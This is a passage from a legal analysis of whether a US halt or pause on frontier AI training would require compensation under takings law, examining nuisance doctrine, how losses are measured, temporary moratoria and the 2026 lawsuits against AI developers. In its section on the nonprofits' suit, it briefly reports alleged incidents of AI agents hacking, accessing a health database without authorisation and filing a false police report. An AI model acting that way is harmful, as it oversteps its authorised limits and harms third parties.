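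### Is a model dangerous when nobody is running it?

Model weights do nothing while they sit on a disconnected disk, but nuisance law can reach things that are dangerous merely to store. In *Heeg v. Licht* (1880), a man's powder magazine exploded and damaged a neighbour's building. New York's highest court held that keeping gunpowder could be a nuisance, depending on the place and quantity, even if the owner had been careful.

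Model weights are dangerous only if someone runs them, so the government would have to show that thieves or the developer's own staff were likely to do so. This is plausible for a model that can design weapons, because one theft could put copies beyond recovery. It is much less plausible for a file in an encrypted archive with no network connection. Under *Lucas*, one factor a court should consider is how easily the harm can be avoided. An order to lock up an idle model would therefore fit the nuisance argument better than an order to destroy it.

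### Does it matter that the business was lawful and useful?

Mugler and Hadacheck lost even though their businesses were lawful when they began. Prior lawfulness counts for more under *Lucas*, because years of open and lawful training suggest that nuisance law permitted it. But frontier training has a short history, and much of the evidence of danger dates from 2026, so the government could fairly argue that judges had not had time to consider whether it is a nuisance.

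An activity's usefulness affects both whether it is a nuisance and what a court does about it. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), dust and vibration from a New York cement plant were harming its neighbours. The plant's owner had invested more than $45 million in it and employed over 300 people there, while the permanent damage to the neighbours came to $185,000. New York's highest court let the plant keep running if its owner paid them for that damage. A developer would argue that its models are worth far more to their users than the harm they have caused so far. But money could repair the harm in *Boomer*, and no court could accept damages as the remedy for a catastrophe that killed most of the people entitled to receive them.

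### The suit to freeze five developers

A California court may soon have to consider whether frontier training is a nuisance. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying a system more capable than its best one on the day of the filing. According to Hetzscholdt, the order would also bar AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable AI by themselves. Existing models could stay in use, so the plaintiffs are asking for a halt with grandfathering.

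They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction against unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
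- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to control.

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning one that affects a whole community. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, they cite past incidents and possible future harm. The incidents include an attempt to hack a university library, unauthorised access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs also quote the companies' executives on the risk of catastrophe.

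Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the plaintiffs cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. That would help the plaintiffs connect the companies to what their agents did. They also invoke the state's policy of promoting the safe development of frontier AI, but this could also hurt their case, because a state that promotes safe development presumably regards development as lawful.

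To sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, the plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), so they have a reasonable chance on this point. The injunction is much harder to get. California courts sometimes refuse to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex economic policy, and a judge could easily decide that freezing an industry is a job for the legislature.

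By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately reply to reporters.

### The state suits

State governments have made narrower requests. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. On 28 September, he asked a court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight (News Service of Florida, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). The motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models and would resume only with further safeguards, which may make an order seem less urgent.

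Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. They accuse it of misleading consumers and creating a public nuisance by endangering residents' health, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Among other remedies, they want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI responded by citing its parental controls and other protections for young users, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

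California's attorney general sued in November, also calling OpenAI a public nuisance (Associated Press, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). An attorney general does not have to prove a personal loss, so this case avoids one of the nonprofits' problems.

Courts disagree about whether public nuisance covers lawful products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court took the opposite view and threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. A public nuisance claim against OpenAI could therefore succeed in one state and fail in another.

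### How a ruling would affect compensation

A final judgment that training stronger models is a public nuisance would greatly help a government defending a halt. It would mean that existing California law already forbade the activity, which is what the exception in *Lucas* requires. Under California's rules on repeated litigation, a company that has fully argued an issue and lost usually cannot argue it again, even against a different opponent. The federal government could therefore try to use the judgment against all five developers. A judgment for the companies would not bind the federal government in the same way, because it is not a party to the case.

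The grounds of the decision would matter as much as the result. A finding that OpenAI misled parents would not bear on whether anyone may train a frontier model. A finding that agents broke computer-access laws would not either, since a developer could obey those laws and continue training. A temporary injunction would also carry little weight later, because the judge would have decided only that the plaintiffs were likely to win.

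A defeat for the nonprofits might also leave the nuisance question open, because the judge could rule that they had no right to sue or that only the legislature could order a freeze. Owners would benefit only if the judge found, on the evidence, that frontier training is not a nuisance. Even then, Congress could ban it, and the government could rely on *Mugler* and *Hadacheck* against claims for any loss that was less than total.

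A permanent injunction would also reduce the property that a later national halt could take. Courts value property on the day of the taking, and a developer that California had already barred from building stronger models could hardly claim that Congress had taken away its chance to build them. Models already on sale would keep their value under the injunction the nonprofits want, so a federal order to withdraw them could still lead to a substantial claim.

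## How much must a firm lose if narrower AI stays lawful?

A frontier developer under a halt could still sell narrower AI and rent out its chips, so it would rarely lose everything. How large its loss looks depends on the property a court measures it against, which lawyers call the denominator. A law that makes one model worthless destroys all of that model's value, but perhaps only a small part of the company's. The choice of denominator can also decide which legal test applies, because a total loss may come under *Lucas* while a partial one comes under *Penn Central*.

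### From coal mines to a family cabin

In a commentary on *Murr v. Wisconsin*, the most recent major case, Glicksman (2017) notes that the Supreme Court has struggled with this question for nearly a century and given conflicting answers. The justices already disagreed in *Pennsylvania Coal*, the 1922 decision against a ban on mining under houses. Justice Holmes looked at the coal the company had to leave in the ground and thought the law had nearly the same effect as destroying it. Justice Brandeis, dissenting, would have compared that coal with the company's whole property. He said owners should not gain rights against the public by dividing their land into surface and subsoil.

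Brandeis's approach has mostly prevailed. In *Keystone Bituminous Coal v. DeBenedictis* (1987), Pennsylvania had again made mining companies leave coal in place to support buildings. The companies claimed that the state had taken 27 million tons. The Court compared this with the 1.46 billion tons in their mines, found a loss of less than 2%, and ruled against them 5–4. Chief Justice Rehnquist, in dissent, considered the 27 million tons a separate property that the state had destroyed completely.

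The U.S. Supreme Court's *Concrete Pipe & Products of Cal., Inc. v. Construction Laborers Pension Trust* (1993) applied the same reasoning to a company's finances. A concrete maker had left a pension plan it shared with other employers, and federal law required it to pay part of the plan's shortfall. The company said the payment would consume 46% of its shareholders' equity and that the government had taken this money "in its entirety". The Court answered that any part the government takes is taken in its entirety, so the argument would turn every partial loss into a total one. The pension plan wanted to measure the loss against the parent company's wealth, but the Court left that question open because the concrete maker lost even on its own figures.

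*Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017) concerned four siblings who owned two adjoining lots on the St. Croix River, one with a family cabin and the other empty. They wanted to sell the empty lot to pay for work on the cabin, but local rules treated the lots as one because both were small and had the same owners. Figures in the case imply that the empty lot was worth about $398,000 if it could be built on and $40,000 if it could not, or 90% less. The two lots together would have been worth $771,000 without the restriction and $698,300 with it, or 9% less. The Court treated the lots as one property and found no taking.

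It rejected two simpler definitions of the property. As Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, explains, the Court would neither count only the part that a rule restricts nor let state law settle the matter. It told courts to consider three factors:

- how state and local law treat the land
- the land's physical characteristics
- its value under the regulation, including any benefit to the owner's other land.

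These factors help a court decide whether a reasonable owner would have expected the law to treat the holdings as one property or several. According to Willamette Law Online's *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), a court can measure the loss against the combined property under both the total-loss rule and the ordinary test.

Pilon, a property-rights advocate at the Cato Institute, objects that combining the lots let the state avoid paying for one that was worthless by itself. Chief Justice Roberts dissented and would have defined the property by state property law, partly to avoid a definition he called "litigation-specific," according to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. His rule is more predictable, but it would help developers less than landowners because no public register records the boundaries of AI models.

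Farber (2017), in *Murr v Wisconsin and the Future of Takings Law*, saw the decision as a sign that the Court was largely content with existing takings law. That is less certain now, because Justices Kennedy, Ginsburg and Breyer, three of the five in the majority, have left the Court, and property owners won a major victory in *Cedar Point* in 2021. A developer could reasonably hope for a narrower denominator than *Murr* suggests, but lower courts would have to follow *Murr* until the Supreme Court changed it.

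### Losing the right to sell

Owners can also try to divide property into separate rights. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the ban on selling eagle feathers had removed their whole opportunity to profit from their artefacts. The Court described ownership as a bundle of rights and held that destroying one "strand" is not a taking when the owner had the full bundle. It also called lost future profits a "slender reed" for a takings claim, because courts are not especially good at predicting them.

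A government defending a ban on selling a model could also point out that the traders remained free to sell artefacts without protected feathers, just as a developer could still sell narrower AI. But the Court mentioned those other sales only in rejecting a separate complaint about the traders' right to pursue their occupation, so the comparison is suggestive rather than binding.

*Hodel v. Irving* (1987) limits *Andrus*. Congress had required very small shares of Native American reservation land to pass to the tribe when their owners died. The owners could still use or sell their shares while they lived, but the Court found a taking because the right to pass property to one's family was too important to abolish. A developer would argue that the right to sell a commercial product is just as important. That argument is difficult while *Andrus* stands, because the owners in that case also lost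 the right to sell.

### One loss, four percentages

The $500 billion developer from the earlier example shows how much the denominator matters. Its value consisted of $300 billion for future frontier models, $120 billion for models on sale and $80 billion for hardware. Suppose that the $300 billion includes $20 billion for one model almost ready for release. For the last row, suppose also that the developer belongs to a parent company worth $3 trillion in total.

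| Denominator | Value | Loss from a halt on new models | Loss if existing models are also withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unreleased model | $20 billion | 100% | 100% |
| Programme for new frontier models | $300 billion | 100% | 100% |
| The firm | $500 billion | 60% | 84% |
| The parent company | $3 trillion | 10% | 14% |

What counts as part of the programme is also open to dispute. If a court included the models already on sale, the programme would be worth $420 billion, and a halt on new models would destroy 71% of that value.

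Courts have refused compensation for losses larger than most of these. In *Concrete Pipe* (1993), the Supreme Court cited *Hadacheck*, where the brickyard lost about 92.5% of its value, and *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), where zoning reduced the value of industrial land by about 75%. Both cases predate the *Penn Central* test, but the Court still relied on them. In *Lucas*, it acknowledged that an owner who loses 95% of a property's value may receive nothing, while one who loses all of it receives full compensation.

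The courts that would hear claims over a national halt have been somewhat more generous. The turkey farmers in *Yancey* won after losing 77%. But in *Walcek v. United States* (2001), the Court of Federal Claims said that it had generally required losses well above 85%, and in *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), the Federal Circuit knew of no case that had found a taking where the loss was below 50%. On these figures, the parent company's claim would almost certainly fail. The independent firm's claim would probably fail if the halt covered only new models. If the government also withdrew the firm's existing models, it would have a serious but difficult claim.

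Even 60% may overstate the firm's loss. Most of the $300 billion is hoped-for profit from models that do not exist, which courts do not treat as property. If a court left the $300 billion out of both the loss and the firm's total value, the firm would have $200 billion of existing assets. A halt on new models would take almost none of that, apart from any fall in the price of its chips. Withdrawal would take $120 billion, or 60%.

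The loss would be smaller still if the firm could use its staff and data to build a business in narrower, specialised tools. If that business were worth $50 billion, the loss on the original figures would fall from 60% to 50%, or from 84% to 74% with withdrawal. The government would therefore want to show that the lawful market was large, and the firm would want to show that it had no advantage there over smaller companies.

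### Are a model's weights a separate property?

A developer would have the strongest claim if a court treated each model's weights as separate property, because withdrawing a model would then cause a total or nearly total loss. There are good arguments for doing so. The weights are a distinct file that the developer can license or sell without selling the company. Developers give each model its own name and price, and trade-secret law can protect its weights separately. A court that adapted *Murr*'s factors from land to software might treat these facts as equivalent to lot lines.

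The best precedent for the developer is *Lost Tree Village v. United States* (2013). The federal government refused a Florida property company a permit to fill wetlands on a 4.99-acre plot. The trial judge combined the plot with some of the company's nearby land, put the loss at about 58% and rejected the claim. The Federal Circuit held that the plot should be assessed alone, because the company had treated it as separate from the rest of its development. On that basis the loss was 99.4%, and the company eventually won about $4.2 million. A developer that had licensed one model to an outside company, and kept separate accounts and staff for it, could make a similar argument.

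A developer's models usually look much less separate. The developer uses the same data, code, engineers and chips for successive models. Many customers subscribe to a service and move to the next model when it arrives. Those customers see the models as versions of one product, and a court probably would too. The Court in *Keystone* also warned against letting an owner define its property as exactly what the law restricts. If each model counted separately, almost any ban on a model could count as a total loss.

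The government also benefits because courts applying *Murr* consider the owner's other property. If a halt on new models raised the value of the models already on sale from $120 billion to $180 billion, the firm's net loss would be $240 billion, or 48%. A developer that counted only its unreleased model would leave the $60 billion gain out of its claim.

The government has the better argument that a family of models sold through one service is a single piece of property, but a model with its own buyers and accounts could reasonably count as separate property. Even then, a 100% loss would not guarantee compensation. In *Concrete Pipe*, the Supreme Court refused to apply the total-loss rule for land to a company's money, and a court might do the same with software.

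### What are the chips worth when everyone is selling?

The firm's loss stays below 100% mainly because of its $80 billion of hardware. An owner selling alone could probably get a normal price for it for use in other computing. But a halt would put many owners in the same position at the same time, and the most likely buyers of large clusters are other AI companies.

The closure of American aerospace plants in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended, provides a partial comparison. Ramey and Shapiro found in *Displaced Capital* (2001) that equipment from these plants sold for much less than its replacement cost, even after adjusting for age, and that specialised equipment sold at the steepest discounts. AI chips are more versatile than many aerospace tools, but the networks and cooling systems around a training cluster are closer to the specialised equipment.

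If the firm's hardware lost half its value, its total loss would rise from 60% to 68% under a halt on new models, and from 84% to 92% with withdrawal. The two policies would probably affect hardware prices differently. If existing models stayed in use, their owners could move training chips to serving customers, and demand for that work might grow. Withdrawal would end both uses at once. Export controls could also keep American owners from selling to some foreign buyers, which would push prices down further.

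A court might not count the whole fall in the chips' value. Market value normally means what a willing buyer would pay a seller under no pressure to sell, so the government could object to using prices from the first weeks of panic. It could also argue that an oversupply from before the halt caused part of the fall. The developer should still be able to claim a lasting fall that the law caused, because courts usually compare the property's value with and without the restriction. The developer would need real sale or rental prices to prove that loss, and chips lose value quickly anyway as faster ones arrive.

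### The specialist and the conglomerate

If courts use the whole firm as the denominator, a specialised developer such as Anthropic has a stronger claim than a diversified company such as Google that owns the same assets. In the example, a $420 billion loss is 84% of the specialised developer's value but 14% of the diversified company's.

The difference makes some sense when the other businesses benefit from the halt or can use the affected assets. A company with a large cloud business can rent its idle training chips to customers more easily than a specialist can. A company that would go bankrupt also bears a heavier burden than one that can keep paying its staff and lenders.

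Compensation for a taking is meant to pay for the property taken, not to keep the owner solvent, and a company's unrelated income from advertising or rockets does not make its weights less valuable. Corporate size is also a poor measure of how much the owners suffer. A pension fund with small stakes in Anthropic and hundreds of other companies may lose a smaller share of its wealth than a conglomerate's founder who holds nothing else. Shareholders can diversify on their own, so it is hard to see why the public should owe more when a company has not diversified for them.

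A denominator based on corporate size would also encourage companies to split up. If a parent could measure its loss against a subsidiary, it could move its frontier AI work into one before the law passed, or even set up a separate company for each model. *Concrete Pipe* left open whether the parent or the subsidiary is the denominator. A court could apply *Murr*'s test of reasonable expectations and give little weight to a subsidiary created only after Congress began debating a halt.

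The most reasonable denominator is the business that uses the affected assets together, whoever owns it. In the example, that is the $500 billion AI business, so the percentages would be 60% and 84% for both the specialist and the conglomerate. *Lost Tree* supports looking at how the owner managed its property, although it concerned land and no court has applied it to an AI company. A conglomerate would need separate accounts for its AI business, which are difficult to produce when the same chips also run its search engine.

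## Is a temporary pause treated differently from a permanent ban?

A pause leaves the owner with the prospect of resuming work, which is worth less the longer the pause lasts. The developer in the earlier example is worth $500 billion, $300 billion of it in models it has yet to build. A permanent ban eliminates that $300 billion, or 60% of the firm's value. If a pause only delays the income from those models by 32 months, and investors want a return of 12% a year, the loss is about $78 billion, or 16%. The loss would be larger if foreign rivals won the customers in the meantime. American courts are more lenient towards temporary restrictions than permanent ones, but they do not automatically excuse them.

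### A campground and a lake

After a flood destroyed a church's campground in 1978, Los Angeles County banned building on the site under an interim ordinance. The church sued for compensation, but California's courts would not award any for the period before a judge had found the restriction excessive. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church of Glendale v. County of Los Angeles* (1987). If a regulation has taken all use of a property, the government must compensate the owner for the time the regulation applied, even if it is later repealed.

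The justices assumed, as the California courts had, that the flood ordinance was a taking, and sent the case back without deciding whether it was. The church then lost and received no payment, although its case had established the right to payment for temporary takings.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) addressed the question that *First English* had left open. Building around Lake Tahoe was sending polluted runoff into the lake and clouding it. A regional agency stopped almost all construction on sensitive lots for 32 months while it wrote a plan. The owners of about 400 vacant lots argued that they had lost all use of their land during those months, so the total-loss rule from *Lucas* should apply.

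The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It reasoned that ownership extends through time as well as space, so a judge may not treat the restricted months as a separate property. Otherwise, every wait for a building permit would count as a total loss. The Court also reasoned that a temporary ban cannot make land worthless, because the land recovers its value when the ban ends.

Chief Justice Rehnquist, who had written *First English*, dissented. He counted the court injunction that followed the moratorium as part of the delay, which he put at almost six years, whereas the "permanent" ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two. He argued that the government would have had to pay rent if it had leased the lots for six years. But Rehnquist (2002), in *Supreme Court Dissenting Opinion III*, accepted that a rule that only delays a final decision on land use need not be a taking.

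*The Impact of Tahoe-Sierra on Temporary Regulatory Takings Law* (Siegel, 2005) explains that the two decisions are consistent because they concern different stages of a case. *Tahoe-Sierra* governs whether a temporary restriction is a taking, and *First English* governs the remedy if it is. A developer would usually have to establish a taking under *Penn Central* before it could receive compensation, which would cover the value of using its property during the pause, not the property's full price.

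### Length, good faith and purpose

In *Tahoe-Sierra*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism". It accepted a 32-month moratorium on building near Lake Tahoe because the trial judge had found that period reasonable. The planning agency had missed its deadlines, but it had worked in good faith on a difficult plan, and construction on the lots was directly linked to the damage to the lake. The delay also disrupted few owners' plans, since people in the area waited an average of 25 years between buying a lot and building on it. A frontier developer that trains a new model every few months could show much greater disruption.

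The Court worried that a duty to pay for every delay would make officials rush. That concern applies strongly to AI, because a department that owed developers money for each month of a pause might issue safety rules before it understood the models. Owners lose most cases under the test the Court chose, though CP&DR, a California planning publication, overstated this when it complained that the test "virtually always favors government interests".

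The government's best precedent for a pause is *Bass Enterprises v. United States* (2004). A company wanted to drill for oil and gas under public land near a planned nuclear waste site, and officials took 45 months to decide whether drilling was safe. Siegel recounts that the trial court first treated the delay as a total loss and found a taking, then reversed itself after *Tahoe-Sierra*. The Federal Circuit agreed that the government owed nothing. The safety concern was serious, and the property was still there when the delay ended.

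### Temporary measures that cost the government money

In *Cienega Gardens v. United States* (2003), owners had built low-income housing with government-insured 40-year mortgages. They had the right to repay after 20 years and then charge market rents, but Congress blocked most early repayments from the late 1980s until 1996. The Federal Circuit found a taking for four of the owners, whose return on investment had fallen by 96%. The government owed them compensation even though the law had been repealed.

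The same court weakened that precedent four years later, when it told judges in a related appeal to compare the loss with the property's whole value, including its value in the years after the restriction. Under that method, the owner in *CCA Associates* (2011) had lost only 18% of the property's value to a restriction that lasted about five years, and received no compensation.

In *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to exempt temporary flooding from the takings clause. The Army Corps of Engineers had changed its releases of water from a dam between 1993 and 2000, and the repeated floods killed hardwood trees in a state wildlife reserve. Arkansas eventually kept an award of about $5.8 million. A developer whose chips became obsolete during a pause could similarly argue that a temporary measure caused a permanent loss, although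 courts treat flooding someone's land more severely than restricting its use.

The most important recent case is *Darby Development v. United States*, about the federal ban on evicting tenants during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention imposed the ban in September 2020. A group of landlords sued for compensation in July 2021, and the Supreme Court ended the ban the next month because the agency had probably exceeded its powers. In August 2024 the Federal Circuit ruled two to one that the landlords had a valid claim for a physical taking, because the ban had forced them to keep tenants who did not pay rent.

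In June 2025 the full court refused by seven votes to three to rehear the case, and the government did not appeal to the Supreme Court by the 3 November deadline. Poist (2025), writing for a landlords' association that had helped bring the suit, expected the next stage to settle how much each landlord would receive (*DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win*). That is a little too confident, because the appeals court decided only that the landlords' complaint could proceed, and they still have to prove their claim. The dissenting judge warned that compensation could exceed $50 billion. Courts also disagree about eviction bans. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Won’t Be Taking on This Takings Case* describes a conflicting Ninth Circuit decision that the Supreme Court declined to review.

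A halt would not force developers to house anyone, so most of *Darby* would not help them. *Darby* would help if the government occupied a data centre or held a company's chips during the pause, because a short physical taking is still a taking and its length affects only the compensation owed.

*Darby* also relaxes the rule that a takings claim requires an authorised government act. The Federal Circuit held that the government can be liable even when officials exceed their powers, provided they act in good faith and within their normal duties, unless Congress has ruled this out. Anthropic could therefore have brought a more credible claim over the suspension of Claude Fable 5, even if export law did not authorise the order. It would still have had to show that the suspension took its property.

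### Pauses without an end date

The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would end once the new department was staffed and had written its rules, which could take years even if everyone worked in good faith. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. An AI department would also have to recruit people who understand frontier models, many of whom work for the companies it would regulate.

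If the department hired steadily, published drafts and finished in 30 months, the pause would look much like the one at Lake Tahoe. If a president refused to nominate a head for the department, a developer could argue that the government was no longer using the time to write rules and had turned the pause into an indefinite ban. *Tahoe-Sierra* would then protect the government much less, because the Court relied heavily on the agency's good faith.

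S. 4214, the data-centre moratorium bill, is more exposed to a takings claim. The text published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office contains no end date, waiver or hardship clause. Building and upgrading could resume only after Congress had passed laws that require federal approval of AI products, prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. The laws would also have to let local communities reject data centres and prevent the centres from raising household electricity bills, and one of the laws would have to end the moratorium expressly.

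Nobody can make Congress pass those laws, and a single party would struggle to get them all through the Senate. The moratorium is also harder to defend as a planning measure. Data centres affect their neighbours' electricity bills fairly directly, much as houses affect the lake, but stopping construction until Congress redistributes wealth looks more like political pressure. Courts would probably still refuse to call the moratorium a total loss, since the owner of a half-finished site could sell the land or build something else on it. But they would have good reason to treat the moratorium as permanent when estimating the owner's loss.

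### Chips age and land does not

Land at Lake Tahoe could still be built on after a 32-month pause, but a chip would be close to obsolete. In 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, partly because AI hardware was improving so quickly. A 32-month pause would use up 53% of a five-year life, so the Court's reasoning that land recovers its value when a pause ends does not fit chips.

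The owner would lose less than 53%, because the chips could do lawful work during the pause. The loss is the share of lifetime earnings that falls within the pause, multiplied by the fraction that lawful work doesn't replace. If lawful work pays 75% as much as frontier training, the loss is a quarter of 53%, or 13%. The last column of the table assumes that a chip earns 30% less each year, which is more realistic because newer chips keep undercutting it.

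| Lawful work pays, compared with normal use | Loss if earnings are steady | Loss if earnings fall 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 73% |
| 50% | 27% | 37% |
| 75% | 13% | 18% |
| 90% | 5% | 7% |

If existing models stayed in use, most training chips could probably earn at least half their normal income by running those models, though they would earn less if every developer moved its chips to that work at once. A takings claim for a loss of 37% or less would almost certainly fail, since the Federal Circuit knew of no taking with a loss under 50%. The percentage would be smaller if a court measured the loss against the whole firm.

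On the falling-earnings assumption, idle chips would lose 85% of their lifetime income in about three and a half years. After the 45-month delay in *Bass*, the oil and gas were still in the ground, but chips left idle for that long would have lost 88% of their lifetime income.

S. 4214 could leave many chips idle. Suppose a company has bought chips for a data centre it is no longer allowed to finish. Installing them in one of its existing AI data centres might count as a forbidden upgrade. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI work, to any country without comparable laws, which would currently exclude nearly every foreign buyer. The company could still sell to small or conventional data centres at home, but probably at a steep discount. It would have one of the strongest claims likely to arise from any temporary AI measure.

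Such an owner could benefit from the method in *CCA Associates*. Five years without market rents cost the building's owner 18% of the value of a property that would stand for decades, but five years is a chip's entire life. Justice Stevens suggested a similar comparison in a part of his 1987 *First English* dissent that no other justice joined, writing that a temporary regulation could be a taking only if it was severe and lasted for "a significant percentage of the property's useful life". Fifteen years later he wrote the majority opinion in *Tahoe-Sierra*. His 1987 test is not law, but a pause that left a chip idle for half its life would plausibly meet it.

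An unreleased model loses value as better ones appear, even though its weights do not wear out. If its earning power halves every year, it loses 84% of that power over a 32-month delay. A halt would make a slower decline more likely, and at 20% a year the loss would be 45%. Foreign developers could increase that loss by releasing better models. A company would also find the loss hard to prove, because a model that has never been on sale has no record of income.

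### Drafting a safer pause

A fixed end date would do the most to reduce the legal risk, because it limits the loss in advance. A 12-month pause would cost the owner of idle chips 20% of their lifetime earnings if those earnings were steady, or 36% if they fell by 30% a year. Repeated extensions would weaken this protection. The Tahoe owners wanted the U.S. Supreme Court to treat a series of "rolling moratoria" as one restriction, but the Court left that question undecided. An end date also creates a safety risk, since developers could resume training before the rules were ready. Congress could reduce that risk by having a temporary compute cap take effect when the full pause expired.

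Regular reviews would help to show good faith if officials had to publish their reasons for continuing the pause. The quarterly reports in S. 4214 would cover matters such as water use, noise and wages at each data centre, but not whether the moratorium was still necessary.

Hardship exemptions would reduce the largest losses, for example by letting an owner make a half-built site weatherproof or install stranded chips in an existing data centre for narrower AI. They would also delay lawsuits, because owners generally have to apply for any available exemption before a court will hear a takings claim. The exemptions should not cover frontier training, because a developer's financial hardship does not reduce the risk from its next model.

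Developers would also need decisions on their applications once the pause ended. The Federal Circuit said in *Wyatt v. United States* (2001) that it would rarely find a taking from permit delay alone without bad faith. Congress could still require the new department to decide within, say, 180 days. If the department missed the deadline, the developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision. Automatic approval would be simpler, but it could allow a dangerous model onto the market because the department was short of staff.

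## Do developers' own warnings weaken their claims?

Some of the people who run frontier developers have said for years that AI might kill everyone. A government defending a halt would quote these warnings, as the nonprofits suing in California already do, to argue that the companies could not have counted on permission to continue. This argument concerns the part of the *Penn Central* test on investment-backed expectations, which are the uses of its property an owner could reasonably count on when it spent the money.

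The Federal Circuit asks whether the owner actually relied on the old rules and whether a reasonable owner would have done so. In *Appolo Fuels v. United States* (2004), a coal company that was barred from strip-mining land near a national park lost its takings claim. The court considered how heavily the government regulated the industry, whether the company knew of the problem behind the restriction when it acquired its leases, and whether it could have anticipated the restriction. Frontier developers have faced far less regulation than a coal company, but they plainly knew of the danger. The parties would dispute whether developers could have anticipated a halt.

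Developers' warnings would matter much less if the government took possession of their chips or weights. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Horne* that people do not expect the government to take away their property, even in a regulated industry.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

The Supreme Court decided *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) solely on the basis of Monsanto's expectations. Companies had to give the EPA safety research to register a pesticide, and Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such research. It sued over a 1978 law that let the agency publish safety data and use one company's research to judge a rival's application. The Court sorted the data by the date Monsanto had submitted it.

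| Date of submission | What the statute said at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about secrecy or use for rivals | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would keep trade secrets confidential and would not use them for rivals without consent | A taking if the EPA broke the promise and Monsanto did not receive full payment |
| After 30 September 1978 | The EPA could publish safety data and, within limits, use research for rivals | No taking |

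Before 1972, a criminal statute punished officials who leaked trade secrets without authority, but the Court did not regard it as a promise to Monsanto. The Court thought a company in an industry of such public concern should have foreseen that the government might want to publish the data. Musser adds that the Court accepted a system that required companies to arbitrate the value of their data before they could sue.

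No federal statute has promised developers that they may keep training frontier models, so the government would compare their position to Monsanto's before 1972. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Monsanto chose to give the government its data in return for a licence, whereas developers needed no licence and gave the government nothing. In *Horne*, the Court refused to extend *Monsanto* to raisin growers because selling produce is not a special benefit that the government grants.

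The comparison would be much stronger under the charter system in the Sanders bill. A developer that accepted a charter knowing that officials could later prohibit its model would resemble Monsanto after 1978. Musser notes that scholars disagree about how far the government can make a company give up property rights in return for a licence.

### Owners who knew the risk

Courts expect companies in heavily regulated fields to anticipate more regulation. In *Concrete Pipe*, the Supreme Court said such companies cannot object when a legislature strengthens an existing scheme to achieve its original aim. Developers could reply that the laws they faced before 2026 mostly concerned disclosure, safety plans and chip exports, and that a halt has a different aim.

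*Good v. United States* (1999) is more worrying for developers. A man bought land in the Florida Keys in 1973 under a contract acknowledging problems in getting permission to dredge and fill it. Two decades later, officials refused him a permit to protect a rare rabbit and a rare rat, neither of which had federal protection when he bought the land. The Federal Circuit still rejected his takings claim because he had known approval would be difficult and, in the court's view, should have seen that the rules might become stricter. A government could use a developer's written warning to investors in the same way.

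The Federal Circuit also ruled against an owner in *Maritrans v. United States* (2003), after Congress ordered the gradual retirement of single-hull oil barges. Proposals to require double hulls went back to the 1970s, which made it harder for the company to claim surprise. But the law let owners keep using their barges for years, while an immediate halt to AI development would give developers no such transition period.

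*Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) limits these arguments. Palazzolo acquired coastal wetland in 1978, after the state had restricted building there. Rhode Island's highest court held that his knowledge of the rules barred his claim. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a state could otherwise escape liability for even an unreasonable rule by waiting for the land to change hands. Justice O'Connor, whose vote the majority needed, wrote that his knowledge should still count as one factor among several. Palazzolo lost when the case returned to Rhode Island.

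If knowing about an existing rule does not by itself defeat a claim, knowing that Congress might someday pass one should not either, though it can weaken the claim.

### What developers said before 2026

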